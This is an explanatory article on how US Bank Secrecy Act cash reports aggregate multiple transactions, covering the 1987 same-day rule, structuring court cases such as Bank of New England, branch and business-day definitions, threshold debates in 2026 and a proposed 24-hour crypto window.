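# How US cash-reporting law adds separate transactions together

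## What are the cash reports, and why do they need a rule for adding transactions together?

The Bank Secrecy Act, a US law passed in 1970 and amended many times since, requires financial institutions to keep records and report certain transactions to the Treasury. Its best-known requirement is that a bank must send the government a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash, meaning banknotes and coins. The report describes the transaction and identifies the people behind it. This creates a record for cash, which doesn't leave one the way a check or wire transfer does.

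The Treasury has primary responsibility for the Bank Secrecy Act and has delegated its administration to one of its bureaus, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN in turn delegates compliance checks to other agencies, according to *4.26.5 Bank Secrecy Act History and Law*, a chapter of the IRS's staff manual. FinCEN's summary of the law, *The Bank Secrecy Act*, gives the cash threshold as a daily total of $10,000 ("daily aggregate amount").

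### Two reports and who files them

Banks, credit unions, casinos, money transmitters and other financial institutions file a currency transaction report (CTR) for cash transactions of more than $10,000. Investigators use the reports in cases of fraud, terrorism, drug dealing and other crime, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. A CTR doesn't imply wrongdoing, and most concern people like a restaurant owner who deposits the cash from a good weekend. Institutions filed 20.5 million CTRs in fiscal 2024, or about 56,000 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025).

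Car dealers, jewelers, lawyers and landlords also take in large sums of cash, but they do not file CTRs. Congress covered them in 1984 with a new section of the tax code, which took effect in January 1985. According to the IRS's *4.26.10 Form 8300 History and Law* (2026), Congress copied nearly all of that section's language into the Bank Secrecy Act in 2001 through the USA PATRIOT Act. A business satisfies both laws by filing Form 8300, normally within 15 days of receiving more than $10,000 in cash in one transaction or in related transactions. The tax code also requires the business to tell the customer in writing, by the end of the following January, that it has reported the payment.

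Only people in business must file Form 8300. The IRS reference guide to the form gives the example of a man who sells his old car for $11,000 in cash. He doesn't have to file because he is not in the business of selling cars. A jeweler who takes $12,000 in cash for a sale must file.

A business that owes a CTR on a sum does not also file Form 8300 on it, so the same receipt does not produce two reports. A casino with gross annual gaming revenue above $1 million files CTRs for its gaming cash, while a smaller one files Form 8300. A hotel or restaurant that belongs to either kind of casino files Form 8300 for the cash it takes in. Similarly, if a customer uses currency to buy a $15,000 cashier's check and gives the check to a car dealer, the bank that issued it reports the currency, and the dealer does not have to treat the check as cash.

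### The trouble with looking at one deposit at a time

If a customer deposits $27,000 in cash all at once, the bank must file a CTR. If the customer instead makes three deposits of $9,000 and the bank looks at each one separately, it files no report, because each deposit is under the threshold. Lowering the threshold to $5,000 would not solve this, because the customer could make six deposits of $4,500.

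The solution is aggregation, which means treating several transactions as one when deciding whether they pass a reporting threshold. If the bank combines the three deposits, they count as a single transaction of $27,000, which the bank must report.

Structuring is the offense of splitting or arranging transactions to evade a reporting requirement. A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report that an institution files when it suspects unlawful activity, including structuring.

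Aggregation differs from both because it ignores motive. A shopkeeper who walks to the bank three times a day because he dislikes leaving money in the till triggers the same CTR as a launderer who makes the same three deposits hoping to avoid one. The rule is useful largely because software can add up deposits without assessing the customer. A SAR, by contrast, requires judgment. A bank must file one on transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the customer designed them to evade reports such as the CTR, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2025). In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed that a bank need not file a SAR merely because a transaction or a series of them comes near $10,000, according to the law firm Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025).

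### Five choices in any aggregation rule

The instruction "add the deposits together" is too vague for a bank to follow. Whoever drafts the rule has to decide five things, and the result for the $27,000 depends on those decisions.

One question is whose transactions to add together. The answer is clear if a man makes all three deposits into his own account. But three employees of a restaurant might each deposit $9,000 in the restaurant's account. No individual would have handled more than $10,000, but the restaurant would have received $27,000. The individual who physically hands over or receives the cash is the conductor, and the restaurant is the person on whose behalf the conductor acts. Adding up transactions only by conductor would miss the restaurant's total, while adding them up only by account holder would miss a courier who deposits $9,000 in each of three strangers' accounts.

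The customer could also make the transactions in different places, such as three branches of one bank or three different banks. To add up transactions from its branches, a bank has to bring its own records together. Adding them up across three banks would be a much larger task, because somebody would have to see the records of all three.

The drafter must also set a period over which transactions are added together, called the aggregation window. With a one-day window, cash deposits of $9,000 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday are three separate totals, and none of them passes the $10,000 threshold. A longer window would catch this customer, but also many others. For example, a shop that deposits $1,000 in cash every working day could pass $10,000 on the eleventh day. The length of the window therefore affects both how many ordinary customers are reported and how far apart an evader must space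 deposits to avoid a report.

Whether cash is coming in or going out is easier to overlook. Suppose the customer deposits $9,000 twice and withdraws $9,000 once, all on the same day. Adding all three transactions gives $27,000. Subtracting the withdrawal from the deposits gives $9,000, which is under the threshold. Totaling cash in and cash out separately gives $18,000 in and $9,000 out, so the deposits alone require a report.

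The last choice is the knowledge standard, which sets what the reporter must know for the rule to apply. Three tellers in three branches may each take a $9,000 deposit without knowing about the other two. The law could hold the bank responsible for what an employee actually realized, what its computers had on record, or what a careful bank would have noticed. The choice determines whether a bank that missed the connection has broken the law.

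Anyone who sets a threshold for something that people can divide up faces the same choices. Lawmakers face them when they write laws on artificial intelligence that count the computing power used to train a model.

US law answers these questions differently for each report. The bank rule is two short paragraphs in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, under *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*. Casinos have their own version. The Form 8300 rule is more scattered, and the table gives only its outline.

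| Choice | Banks: CTR | Other businesses: Form 8300 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose transactions | Those by or on behalf of the same person | Those between the same payer, or the payer's agent, and the same recipient |
| Which places | All domestic branches of the institution | Each branch separately, unless it or a central office would ordinarily have reason to know who pays cash at the others |
| What period | One business day | 24 hours, or longer if the payments are connected; installments count for up to twelve months |
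| Which direction | Cash in and cash out, totalled separately | Cash received only |
| What the reporter must know | That the transactions are by or on behalf of the same person | For payments more than 24 hours apart, that they are connected; having reason to know is enough |

The bank rule adds together only transactions made on the same day, whatever the money was for. Two deposits that day count together even if one is rent and the other a gambling win. The Form 8300 rule can add payments made within a year, but those more than 24 hours apart count together only if they are connected. Suppose the same $27,000 is paid in amounts of $9,000 on three successive days. A bank that receives the payments as deposits files no CTR. A car dealer who receives them as installments on one car has taken $18,000 by the second day and must file Form 8300.

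The difference makes some sense because a dealer can tell from the sales contract which payments go together. A bank account has no comparable document, but a day is at least a unit that every bank already uses to keep its books.

### The $10,000 figure in December 2026

In early December 2026 the general threshold for both reports was still "more than $10,000". The wording matters at the margin. Two cash deposits of $5,000 on one day come to exactly $10,000 and require no CTR, and one further dollar would require it. (The IRS guide slips into "$10,000 or more" in a passage on US territories, though everywhere else it has "more than".)

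The Treasury set the CTR threshold by regulation in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, as GAO notes. Prices have risen more than sevenfold since then, so the equivalent today would be above $70,000. Inflation may partly explain why the number of CTRs has grown by about 62 percent since fiscal 2002.

Pressure to raise the figure grew during 2026. Leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) called the filing thresholds outdated in a June letter to FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki. In July Gacki said the thresholds were under discussion "at the highest levels of Treasury leadership", though FinCEN had left them out of a related rule proposal (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). On September 15 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank had known its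 customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). The thresholds had not been raised by early December.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), a bill known as H.R. 1799, would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000, so the customer with $27,000 would not need to split it to avoid a report. The bill would also update the threshold for inflation every five years and order a review of the reporting requirements, including aggregation. The House Financial Services Committee advanced it by 30 votes to 24, as ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in January.

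H.R. 1799 treats the two reports differently because the CTR threshold is set by Treasury regulation and the Form 8300 threshold by statute. The bill directs the Treasury to rewrite its CTR regulations, which the Treasury could do without being told. Only Congress can change the Form 8300 threshold. The bill changes it in the Bank Secrecy Act but not in the parallel section of the tax code, so on its face a car dealer would still have to file a form with the IRS at $10,000. If Bessent changed the CTR threshold without Congress, the dealer's threshold would stay the same under both laws, and banks would have a different threshold from other businesses.

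In a few places, the threshold for some cash dealings is much lower. Certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico, such as money transmitters, must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more under an order described in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026). An earlier order for parts of California and Texas first set the threshold at $200, but officials raised it to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*.

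John Court of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, asked a House subcommittee in May 2026 to abolish the CTR aggregation requirement, or at least raise the threshold. In his testimony, *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, he argues that the reports take up a great deal of staff time and that law enforcement never opens most of them. GAO likewise found that agencies used only a small portion of the reports. The American Bankers Association asks only for reform of "complex aggregation requirements" and a threshold of at least $30,000.

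Figures from the IRS criminal investigators support the opposite view. The investigators call a CTR "aggregated" when the institution reached $10,000 only by combining a customer's transactions within a business day. In about seven in ten of the investigations that rested solely on a CTR filing, the main subject had at least one aggregated CTR for less than $20,000. The aggregated report may not have opened the case, since the same person may have had other CTRs. But such reports would disappear if Congress abolished aggregation, or if the threshold rose to $30,000.

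## How did several cash transactions in one day come to count as one?

For its first fifteen years, the CTR regulation had no aggregation rule. The Treasury's 1972 version required a bank to report each deposit, withdrawal or other payment that involved "a transaction in currency of more than $10,000". It defined a transaction in currency as one involving "the physical transfer of currency from one person to another". Under that definition, a customer who hands over $9,000 in the morning and another $9,000 in the afternoon seems to have made two transfers, neither large enough to report.

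Officials knew about the gap early. In January 1978 the acting head of the IRS told a House committee chairman that, under the regulations, several checks bought by one person could not be added together to require a report. Three years later the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, told Congress that the Treasury had known of flaws in its regulations since 1975. The Treasury had revised the regulations in July 1980 but still left out multiple transactions, as a federal appeals court recounted in *United States v. Anzalone* (1st Cir. 1985).

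The Treasury put new instructions on the back of the CTR form. They told banks to add up transactions "by or for any person" in any one day, and to treat them as a single transaction if they came to more than $10,000 and the bank was "aware of them". The Eastern District of Wisconsin included the full instructions in an appendix to *United States v. Gimbel* (1985). That court dates this request to add up transactions to 1981, but the First Circuit dates it to 1980.

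That one sentence on a form specified three of the five elements an aggregation rule needs: whose transactions count, over what period, and what the bank must know. It did not specify whether to combine transactions at different branches, or deposits with withdrawals. Its legal force was also uncertain. The First Circuit thought the form did not bind banks, because it was not part of the Code of Federal Regulations, and that banks apparently followed it voluntarily. Judge Bailey Aldrich, who sat on the same case, thought the Treasury had every right to issue instructions through a form.

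### Why the cases were mostly about customers

In most of the cases that tested the 1972 regulation, the government prosecuted a customer rather than the bank. This made the legal question more indirect, because the regulation required the financial institution to report, and no rule required customers to report anything or to arrange their cash in any particular way.

Prosecutors therefore relied on general criminal statutes. One punishes anyone who conceals a material fact from the federal government by a "trick, scheme, or device". Another punishes a person who causes someone else to do what would be a crime if he did it himself. Prosecutors argued that a customer who split his cash had hidden a reportable transaction from the bank and so caused it not to file a report.

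Many judges accepted that argument only if the bank had owed a report in the first place. A customer who made three payments of $9,000 had caused a failure to file if they counted as one transaction of $27,000, but not if they counted as three, because the bank then had no duty to file. So courts deciding whether to uphold a conviction had to work out what counted as one transaction, with very little legal text to guide them. They also had to ask whether that text had given the defendant fair warning, which the Constitution requires before the government can punish anyone.

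The federal appeals courts, called circuits, each cover a region, and one circuit's rulings don't bind the others, so the same conduct could be a crime in one part of the country and lawful in another.

### One visit to one bank

The easiest cases involved a customer who split a sum on paper and moved the cash all at once. The defendant in the Fifth Circuit case *United States v. Thompson* (1979) was George Thompson, chairman of the Ridglea Bank in Fort Worth, Texas. He had told a borrower named Welch that future loans would stay under $10,000 to avoid a report. When Welch came in for $45,000 on March 9, 1977, Thompson had five $9,000 notes prepared, according to the court's opinion. Welch testified that Thompson knew the money would buy cocaine, but Thompson denied it.

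The Fifth Circuit upheld Thompson's conviction for causing his bank not to file a report. In its view, the borrower had received $45,000 in one transaction despite the five notes. Thompson's loan came before the new form instruction, so the court relied on the word "transaction" alone. It also rejected a comparison with tax planning. A taxpayer may arrange a deal so that a tax does not apply, but the judges thought splitting a loan to defeat a reporting requirement was different.

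In *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983), the Eleventh Circuit took this reasoning further. Tobon and a companion named Roman went to ten financial institutions. At each one, they used false names and each bought a cashier's check for about $9,000 at almost the same moment. Neither handed over more than $10,000 at any institution, but the court still found ten transactions of about $18,000, because all the money was Tobon's and Roman was buying for him. It treated the pair as a single "person", a term the regulation defined broadly enough to include associations and joint ventures.

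In *Gimbel*, Judge Curran declined to follow what *Tobon-Builes* had called a "substance-over-form approach", because courts are supposed to resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. He pointed out that the Eleventh Circuit had also described the pair as "principal/agent", a category missing from the regulation's definition.

### Several branches or several accounts in a day

The courts disagreed most clearly about customers who returned to the same bank, or went to another of its branches, later the same day.

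In *United States v. Giancola*, a 1986 Eleventh Circuit case, two men bought $88,740 of cashier's checks over two days in October 1983. Over two days in June 1984, they bought $179,122 of money orders at 32 banks, savings institutions or branches. They made some of the purchases at different branches of the same bank on the same day, and these totaled more than $10,000. In their defense, the men cited the regulation's definition of a financial institution as "each agency, branch, or office" of a bank, which seemed to give each branch its own $10,000 threshold.

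The court relied on the regulation's underlying statute. That statute places the reporting duty on a financial institution and defines the term to include "an insured bank". Since a regulation should not conflict with its statute, the judges read "financial institution" to mean the bank with all its branches. The bank therefore had to report the day's total. A federal court in Georgia had read the definition the same way two years earlier in *United States v. Sanchez*, citing the instructions for the CTR form as support.

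Judge Hill dissented. He agreed that the government ought to know about large cash dealings and that the defendants had acted against its wishes, but he wrote that nobody may be convicted "merely for acting contrary to the wishes of the government". He seems to have had the stronger case on whether the law gave enough warning. A customer who looked up the regulation would have found each branch listed as an institution and had to work out that the statute overrode it.

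The same court applied *Giancola* later that year to Jacobo Cure, who delivered cash to a couple whose runner bought checks at several branches of a bank. By then the Treasury had proposed a rule on totaling same-day transactions, and Cure argued that nobody would propose a rule that already existed. The court replied that, for transactions within one institution, the proposal matched the law already in force in the Eleventh Circuit. In *United States v. Lafaurie*, the Eleventh Circuit restated that law to include exchanges by a customer's "partners or associates".

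The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Reinis* (1986). A man and his agents had bought several cashier's checks from one bank at different times on the same day. The court held that the bank owed no report, because no single transfer of cash involving him or any one agent had passed $10,000. The Fourth Circuit later sided with the Eleventh in *United States v. McAfee* (1987), which concerned ten cashier's checks bought for cash at three banks in one day, with a total above $10,000 at each bank. The court reinstated the charges, relying on its recent decision about a man who had split his daily deposits between separate tellers or branches.

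Splitting cash between accounts was a less effective way to avoid a report. In *United States v. Heyman* (1986), a customer's deposit of more than $10,000 was divided into small sums and put into different accounts that the customer held at one institution, all on the same day. The Second Circuit held that the institution had to report the deposit. This fits the 1972 definition fairly well, since that definition depended on cash passing between people and did not mention accounts.

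### Several banks

In June 1983 Douglas Denemark agreed to buy a house in Tampa, Florida, for $155,000 and arrived at the closing with a briefcase full of cash. The title company would not take it. He drove to a bank to exchange the cash for a cashier's check, learned that the bank would have to file a report, and left. He then exchanged two piles of $9,900 for two personal checks from people at the title company. For the rest, he bought cashier's checks for $9,900 each at banks around Tampa.

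A trial judge convicted Denemark of concealing a transaction of about $154,000. The government argued on appeal that the banks' duties were irrelevant, because the crime was the scheme to hide the money from the IRS. The Eleventh Circuit reversed the conviction in *United States v. Denemark* (1986). It distinguished *Thompson* and *Tobon-Builes*, where a single institution had taken part in a transaction of more than $10,000. None of the fourteen institutions in Denemark's case had, so none owed a report.

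The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *United States v. Varbel* (1986), where the defendant had used $50,000 to buy six cashier's checks from six banks in three days. It ruled the same way in another case, where agents visited 19 bank locations and handled more than $100,000 a day. A California trial court had also reached this result in a case involving three checks from three banks in one day.

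In *Gimbel*, Judge Curran thought the law clearly did not require separate institutions to aggregate a day's transactions. He compared the reporting law to a naval blockade. If the government stationed ships off Florida to catch drug runners, and no law required captains to sail toward them, a captain who found a gap and steered through it would commit no crime. Curran used the comparison in dismissing an indictment against a lawyer accused of breaking up clients' cash and passing it through his firm's trust account, but it fits Denemark's trip around Tampa even better.

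### Several days

Theodore Anzalone bought twelve checks from the Haymarket Cooperative Bank in Boston in late 1980, each for less than $10,000. He bought three on November 13, for a little over $25,000 in all, and the other nine on separate dates between November 18 and December 1, for $75,000. All twelve went to one brokerage firm to pay for bonds. The government charged him on the theory that he had carried out a single "structured" transaction of $100,000.

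The First Circuit threw out the conviction. The judges found nothing in the law or the regulation that required a customer to tell his bank that he was splitting a sum. If the government wanted such a duty, they wrote, it should "require so in plain language". They added that the bank had committed no crime either, because it did not know that the purchases were connected.

Judge Aldrich agreed about the later dates. He thought it absurd to jail a man who buys an $8,500 check on Monday and another on Tuesday for not buying both on Monday. But on November 13, Anzalone had bought one check at the bank's East Boston branch and two more from different tellers at its Hanover Street branch. Aldrich thought the bank knew enough that it had to report that day's purchases, and that Anzalone might be guilty of trying to hide them. The prosecutors had treated all the dates as one scheme, so the court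 did not have to rule on November 13 separately.

The circuits disagreed less about aggregation than a later Justice Department brief suggests. The brief lists the Second, Fifth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits on the government's side and the First, Seventh, Eighth and Ninth on the other, but it sorts them by whether they would punish customers, not by when they thought a bank owed a report. Courts generally found that a bank owed a report when one customer moved more than $10,000 in a single visit, and that no report was due when no single bank received more than $10,000. They disagreed mainly about repeat visits to the same bank on the same day.

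### The Bank of New England's 31 withdrawals

The defendant in the best-known case of the period was the Bank of New England. James McDonough went to its Prudential Branch several times a month to withdraw large amounts of cash from corporate accounts. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he asked for blank checks, made them payable to cash for amounts between $5,000 and $9,000, and handed two to four of them together to one teller. The teller recorded each check as a separate item but gave him all the cash at once, always more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

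Prosecutors originally brought charges over 36 withdrawals. The trial judge dismissed five counts because McDonough had taken cashier's checks instead of currency on those occasions. The jury acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy, but convicted the bank on the remaining 31 counts.

On appeal the bank argued that the regulation had not warned it. No check reached $10,000, and the rules did not mention adding checks together. The bank could also cite the IRS's head of criminal investigation, who had told a House subcommittee in 1986 that the regulations did not require banks to report several same-day transactions that exceeded $10,000 only in total.

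In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit considered such statements irrelevant because, in its view, McDonough had never made multiple transactions. The court went back to the 1972 definition, which depends on the physical transfer of currency. Each time, one teller had passed McDonough more than $10,000 "in a single motion". The court counted that as one transfer and therefore one transaction, regardless of how many checks he used to obtain the cash.

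The court's ruling was narrow because it relied on the single handover. Suppose McDonough had brought two checks for $6,000 each. If he had cashed them together, he would have received $12,000 in one transfer, and the bank would have had to report it. If he had cashed one at ten o'clock and the other at three, each transfer would have been $6,000, and the court's reasoning would not have applied.

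The judges noted that some courts required a report when a customer visited several branches in a day, but said they "need not decide" the question because each of the 31 withdrawals had involved one visit to one branch. They also had less reason to decide it by June 1987, since the Treasury had just rewritten the regulation.

### What the bank knew

The bank's other main argument was about its state of mind. Failing to file was a crime only if it was willful, meaning that the bank knew of the reporting requirement and intended to disobey it. A bank has no mind of its own, so the jury needed instructions on how to determine what an organization with many employees knew and intended.

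The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find that the bank knew withdrawals like these had to be reported. The bank knew if any employee, acting within the scope of the job, knew. The jury could also treat the bank's knowledge as "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", an idea lawyers call collective knowledge. Under this idea, if one employee understood one part of the reporting requirement, a second another part and a third the rest, the bank understood all of it.

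The bank objected that the instruction removed the need to prove that it had broken a legal duty it knew about. It argued that a jury could now convict a bank merely for having a poor communications network that failed to bring its employees' information together. The objection is serious because three people who each understand a third of a rule may never realize that the rule applies, and a company that fails to connect them looks careless rather than criminal.

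The First Circuit nevertheless called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". The judges reasoned that corporations divide duties and information among their staff, and should not be able to plead ignorance just because no single employee had all the information.

The jury could not convict the bank solely on knowledge scattered among its employees. It also had to find intent, which it could do if an employee had willfully failed to file or if the bank as an organization had been "flagrantly indifferent" to its obligations.

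There was also plenty of evidence that particular people knew. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff thought McDonough might be a bookmaker and suspected him of splitting his withdrawals to avoid reports. An internal memo later concluded that anyone managing the branch must have known "something strange was going on". But the jury acquitted Murphy, so it may have relied on the conduct of the organization as a whole.

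The instruction also dealt more with knowledge of the law than with knowledge of the cash. One teller saw every check and banknote in each withdrawal, so nobody had to combine what different employees had seen to identify a transaction. The court's language was broad enough to cover cases where that was necessary, but it was not necessary for the McDonough withdrawals.

The appeals court agreed that the form instruction did not by itself require the bank to report McDonough's withdrawals. But a bank memo of May 1983 had told branch managers and head tellers that reportable transactions now included "multiple transactions which aggregate more than $10,000 in any one day". The branch manual contained a similar instruction, and an auditor had discussed the point with both head tellers. The judges used the memo, the manual and the form as evidence that the bank knew such withdrawals were reportable.

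### The 1987 rule

In August 1986, the Treasury proposed moving the form instruction into the regulation, and it received more than 300 comments on the whole package of changes. It published the final rule on April 8, 1987, and the same-day provision took effect on May 8. The text appears in *Treasury Department Adopts Changes to the Requirements Concerning Financial Recordkeeping and Reporting* (1987), a notice from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which then supervised brokers.

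The new provision required a financial institution to treat multiple currency transactions as one if it had knowledge that they were "by or on behalf of any person" and they totaled more than $10,000 in one business day. Cash in and cash out were counted separately. For casinos, the period was 24 hours instead of a business day. The Treasury replaced the form's word "aware" with "has knowledge" after many banks asked what "aware" meant.

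A second provision dealt with branches. The Treasury kept the old definition Giancola's lawyers had relied on, which listed each branch as a financial institution. But it added that, for cash reports, an institution "includes all of its domestic branch offices". The regulation now stated outright what the Eleventh Circuit had needed to infer from the statute.

The Treasury also explained that two people who together put more than $10,000 into one account could trigger a report, as could one person who spread that much over several accounts. A reportable transaction did not have to involve an account at all.

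| How the customer splits the cash | Was a report due before the 1987 rule? | Is one due under the 1987 rule, if the bank has the required knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Several checks or notes, one visit | Yes | Yes |
| Several visits or branches of one bank, one day | Yes in the Eleventh and Fourth Circuits; no in the Ninth for repeat purchases at one bank; undecided in the First | Yes |
| Several accounts at one bank, one day | Yes in the Second Circuit | Yes |
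| Several banks, no more than $10,000 at each | No | No |
| Several days, no more than $10,000 on each | No in the First Circuit, where the bank did not know of the connection | No |

The rule therefore ended the dispute over repeat visits, and judges no longer had to stretch the word "transaction" to cover them. Anzalone's three checks of November 13 would now count together if the bank knew that they were all his. His nine later checks would not, because the 1987 rule does not add together purchases made on different business days, whatever the bank knows. This made matters clearer for banks, because the First Circuit had excused the Haymarket bank on the ground that it did not know of the scheme, which left open whether a bank that did know would have had to file.

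Denemark's fourteen checks would still not require a CTR, because no bank received more than $10,000. Congress dealt with customers like him separately, by making structuring a crime in 1986, before the rule took effect.

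## How does the same-day rule for banks count time, place and direction?

The same-day rule of 1987 is now, with small changes, section 1010.313 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. To apply it, a bank must know which of its offices to include, when each day ends, and how to treat cash that moves in opposite directions. The answers below assume the bank knows that all the cash belongs to one customer.

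### Which offices make up one bank

Under the eCFR text of section 1010.313, a bank and all its domestic branches count as one institution for cash reporting. A customer who deposits $6,000 at a bank's Boston branch and $5,000 at its Worcester branch on the same day has therefore deposited $11,000, and the bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR).

"Domestic" limits the rule to business done within the United States. If a customer deposits $6,000 in New York and $5,000 at the same bank's London branch, the bank does not add the deposits together. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.100 General definitions*, the London branch of an American bank is a "foreign bank". The New York and Chicago branches of a Japanese bank are domestic, so a customer's cash deposits at those branches count together.

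In 1998 FinCEN added to the rule "any recordkeeping facility, wherever located" that holds records of the domestic offices' transactions. It had proposed this alongside a change that let affiliated banks file a single exemption for a shared customer. One commenter objected that large banks, which typically keep their records centrally, would be overburdened. FinCEN kept the provision because the commenter had not explained how central records would lead to more reporting, according to its *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (1998).

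FinCEN said little about why it made this addition. Its main effect seems to be that a bank can't treat its processing center as separate from itself. If the Boston and Worcester branches both send their records to a center in another country, those records still belong to the institution that has to report. The center's location matters less than where the cash changes hands, which must still be a domestic office.

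Bank examiners check that a bank combines cash transactions made throughout the bank. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the FFIEC manual that federal examiners use, says management must ensure that the bank's "systems or practices" do this.

### Banks with the same owner

A holding company can own several legally separate banks. Section 1010.313 covers a bank's branches and does not mention other banks with the same owner. But one bank may take deposits for another, and in 2000 a bank asked FinCEN how to report such deposits.

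In Ruling 2001-1, FinCEN (2001) considered a customer who had an account at Bank A but not at Bank B, which belonged to the same holding company. He deposited $12,000 in cash at Bank B, which accepted it as Bank A's agent and sent Bank A the details. Bank A credited his account, and the banks settled later without moving any cash. FinCEN concluded that both banks technically had to file a CTR, because Bank B had physically received the cash and Bank A had received it through an agent.

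FinCEN wanted only one report, so either bank could skip filing if it knew for a fact that the other had filed. The bank that skipped filing was to keep a copy of the other's report for examiners. The bank that filed had to write "Affiliate Transaction(s)" on the form, so that investigators would know the cash might have changed hands at the other bank.

The bank also asked about smaller deposits that would reach $10,000 only when added together. Suppose the customer deposits $6,000 at Bank A in the morning and $5,000 at Bank B in the afternoon, both for his account at Bank A. Bank B has handled only $5,000, so it has nothing to report. Bank A has received $11,000, including the $5,000 that Bank B took in as its agent, and must file a report if it knows about both deposits.

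FinCEN based Bank A's duty on the agency agreement rather than on the common owner. If the customer instead had an account at each bank, and each bank took his deposit for itself, Bank A would have received $6,000 and Bank B $5,000. Neither would have to file a CTR, even though the same holding company owned both. A bank that merged its subsidiaries into one institution with many branches would therefore have to combine deposits that it could previously count separately.

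### When a business day ends

A bank's business day is now the day on which it "routinely posts a particular transaction", meaning enters it in the customer's account, as the bank normally tells its depositors. The Treasury's example of telling them was a sign at the teller window. The Treasury had first proposed that "business day" should mean "banking day", but commenters pointed out that a bank may work on its books when it is closed to the public. Several suggested using the posting day instead, and the Treasury agreed, as the 1987 notice from NASD recounts.

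The bank's cut-off time can therefore determine whether two deposits are added together. Suppose the cut-off on the bank's sign is 2 p.m., and later transactions post on the next business day. If a customer deposits $6,000 at 1 p.m. on Monday and $5,000 at 3 p.m. that day, the first deposit counts on Monday and the second on Tuesday, so the bank files no CTR. If the customer instead deposits $6,000 at 3 p.m. on Monday and $5,000 at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, both count on Tuesday, and the bank must report $11,000.

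A bank with a 6 p.m. cut-off would instead report the two Monday deposits and would not combine the Monday afternoon deposit with the one on Tuesday morning. The law allows this difference, but the words "routinely" and "normally" suggest that a bank can't choose the date afterwards. If a clerk mistakenly posts Monday's deposit on Wednesday, it presumably still counts on Monday.

When a cash transaction doesn't go through an account, such as an exchange of small bills for large ones, the bank uses the day it would have posted the transaction if an account had been involved, according to BankersOnline's *Bank Secrecy Basics, Part 6 Multiple Transactions*, a guide for bank staff.

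The definition of "business day" based on posting applies only to banks. Money transmitters and securities brokers must also total their cash by business day, but the general definitions include no definition of it for them.

### Nights, weekends and holidays

Under the last sentence of section 1010.313, a deposit made at night or over a weekend or holiday counts as received on the next business day. The bank must therefore add a $6,000 Saturday deposit to a $5,000 Monday deposit and report $11,000.

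The "one-day" window can cover several days. At a bank with a 2 p.m. cut-off, Tuesday's total covers the 24 hours from 2 p.m. on Monday, but Monday's total covers the 72 hours from 2 p.m. on Friday. If Monday is a holiday, Tuesday's total covers the 96 hours from 2 p.m. on Friday.

Shops that do much of their trade at weekends are the most likely to notice this rule. If a café deposits $4,000 on Friday night, $4,000 on Saturday and $4,000 on Sunday, its bank counts all $12,000 as deposited on Monday and files a CTR. If the café makes the same three deposits during the day on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, its bank files nothing. The difference comes entirely from how banks keep their books, so the first case is no more suspicious than the second.

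The weekend sentence mentions only deposits. For a Saturday withdrawal, the bank must apply the general definition of a business day and use the day on which it posts the withdrawal, normally Monday. The two provisions conflict if a bank posts transactions on Saturday and tells its customers so. Saturday is then a business day under the definition, but the weekend sentence still treats a Saturday deposit as received on the next business day. The drafters probably assumed that banks didn't post transactions at weekends.

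Banks asked the Treasury in 1987 about cash machines and night depositories, the secure slots where shopkeepers leave their takings after hours. No teller is present when the customer leaves the cash. The Treasury replied that the bank must report when a teller later processes the cash, if the teller then knows, or the bank's system then shows, that the total has passed $10,000. If a shopkeeper puts $7,000 through the slot on Monday night and brings $4,000 to the counter on Tuesday morning, the bank must report $11,000 for Tuesday.

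### The Postal Service's day and a 24-hour window for crypto

The US Postal Service also files CTRs because it sells money orders for cash, though cash spent on stamps doesn't count. It has no deposit accounts to post transactions to, so section 1010.313 has it add up a customer's transactions over "any one day" instead of a business day. If a customer buys $6,000 of money orders on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday, the Postal Service counts the two days separately and files no CTR. A bank that sold him the same amounts in cashier's checks on those days would normally have to file one.

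In December 2020 FinCEN proposed adding together certain cryptocurrency transfers made within 24 hours, starting with the first transaction not yet reported. Banks and money services businesses would have had to report transfers that totaled more than $10,000 in that period. The proposal covered transfers between a customer's account at one of these businesses and either a self-custodied wallet, which the owner controls without a company in between, or a wallet at an institution in a few listed countries.

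In an example from FinCEN (2020), a customer transfers $6,000 three times, at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. on Tuesday and at 8 a.m. on Wednesday. The first two transfers total $12,000, so the business reports them. The third starts a new 24-hour period, and the business reports it only if the customer transfers more than another $4,000 before 8 a.m. on Thursday.

A fixed day would give the same result for those three transfers, but not if the customer skipped the first one. The remaining transfers, at 7 p.m. on Tuesday and 8 a.m. on Wednesday, are 13 hours apart, so a 24-hour window combines them into a reportable $12,000. A rule that started a new total at midnight would count $6,000 on each day. The 24-hour window makes it harder to avoid a report by waiting for the date to change, but the business has to track a separate window for every customer.

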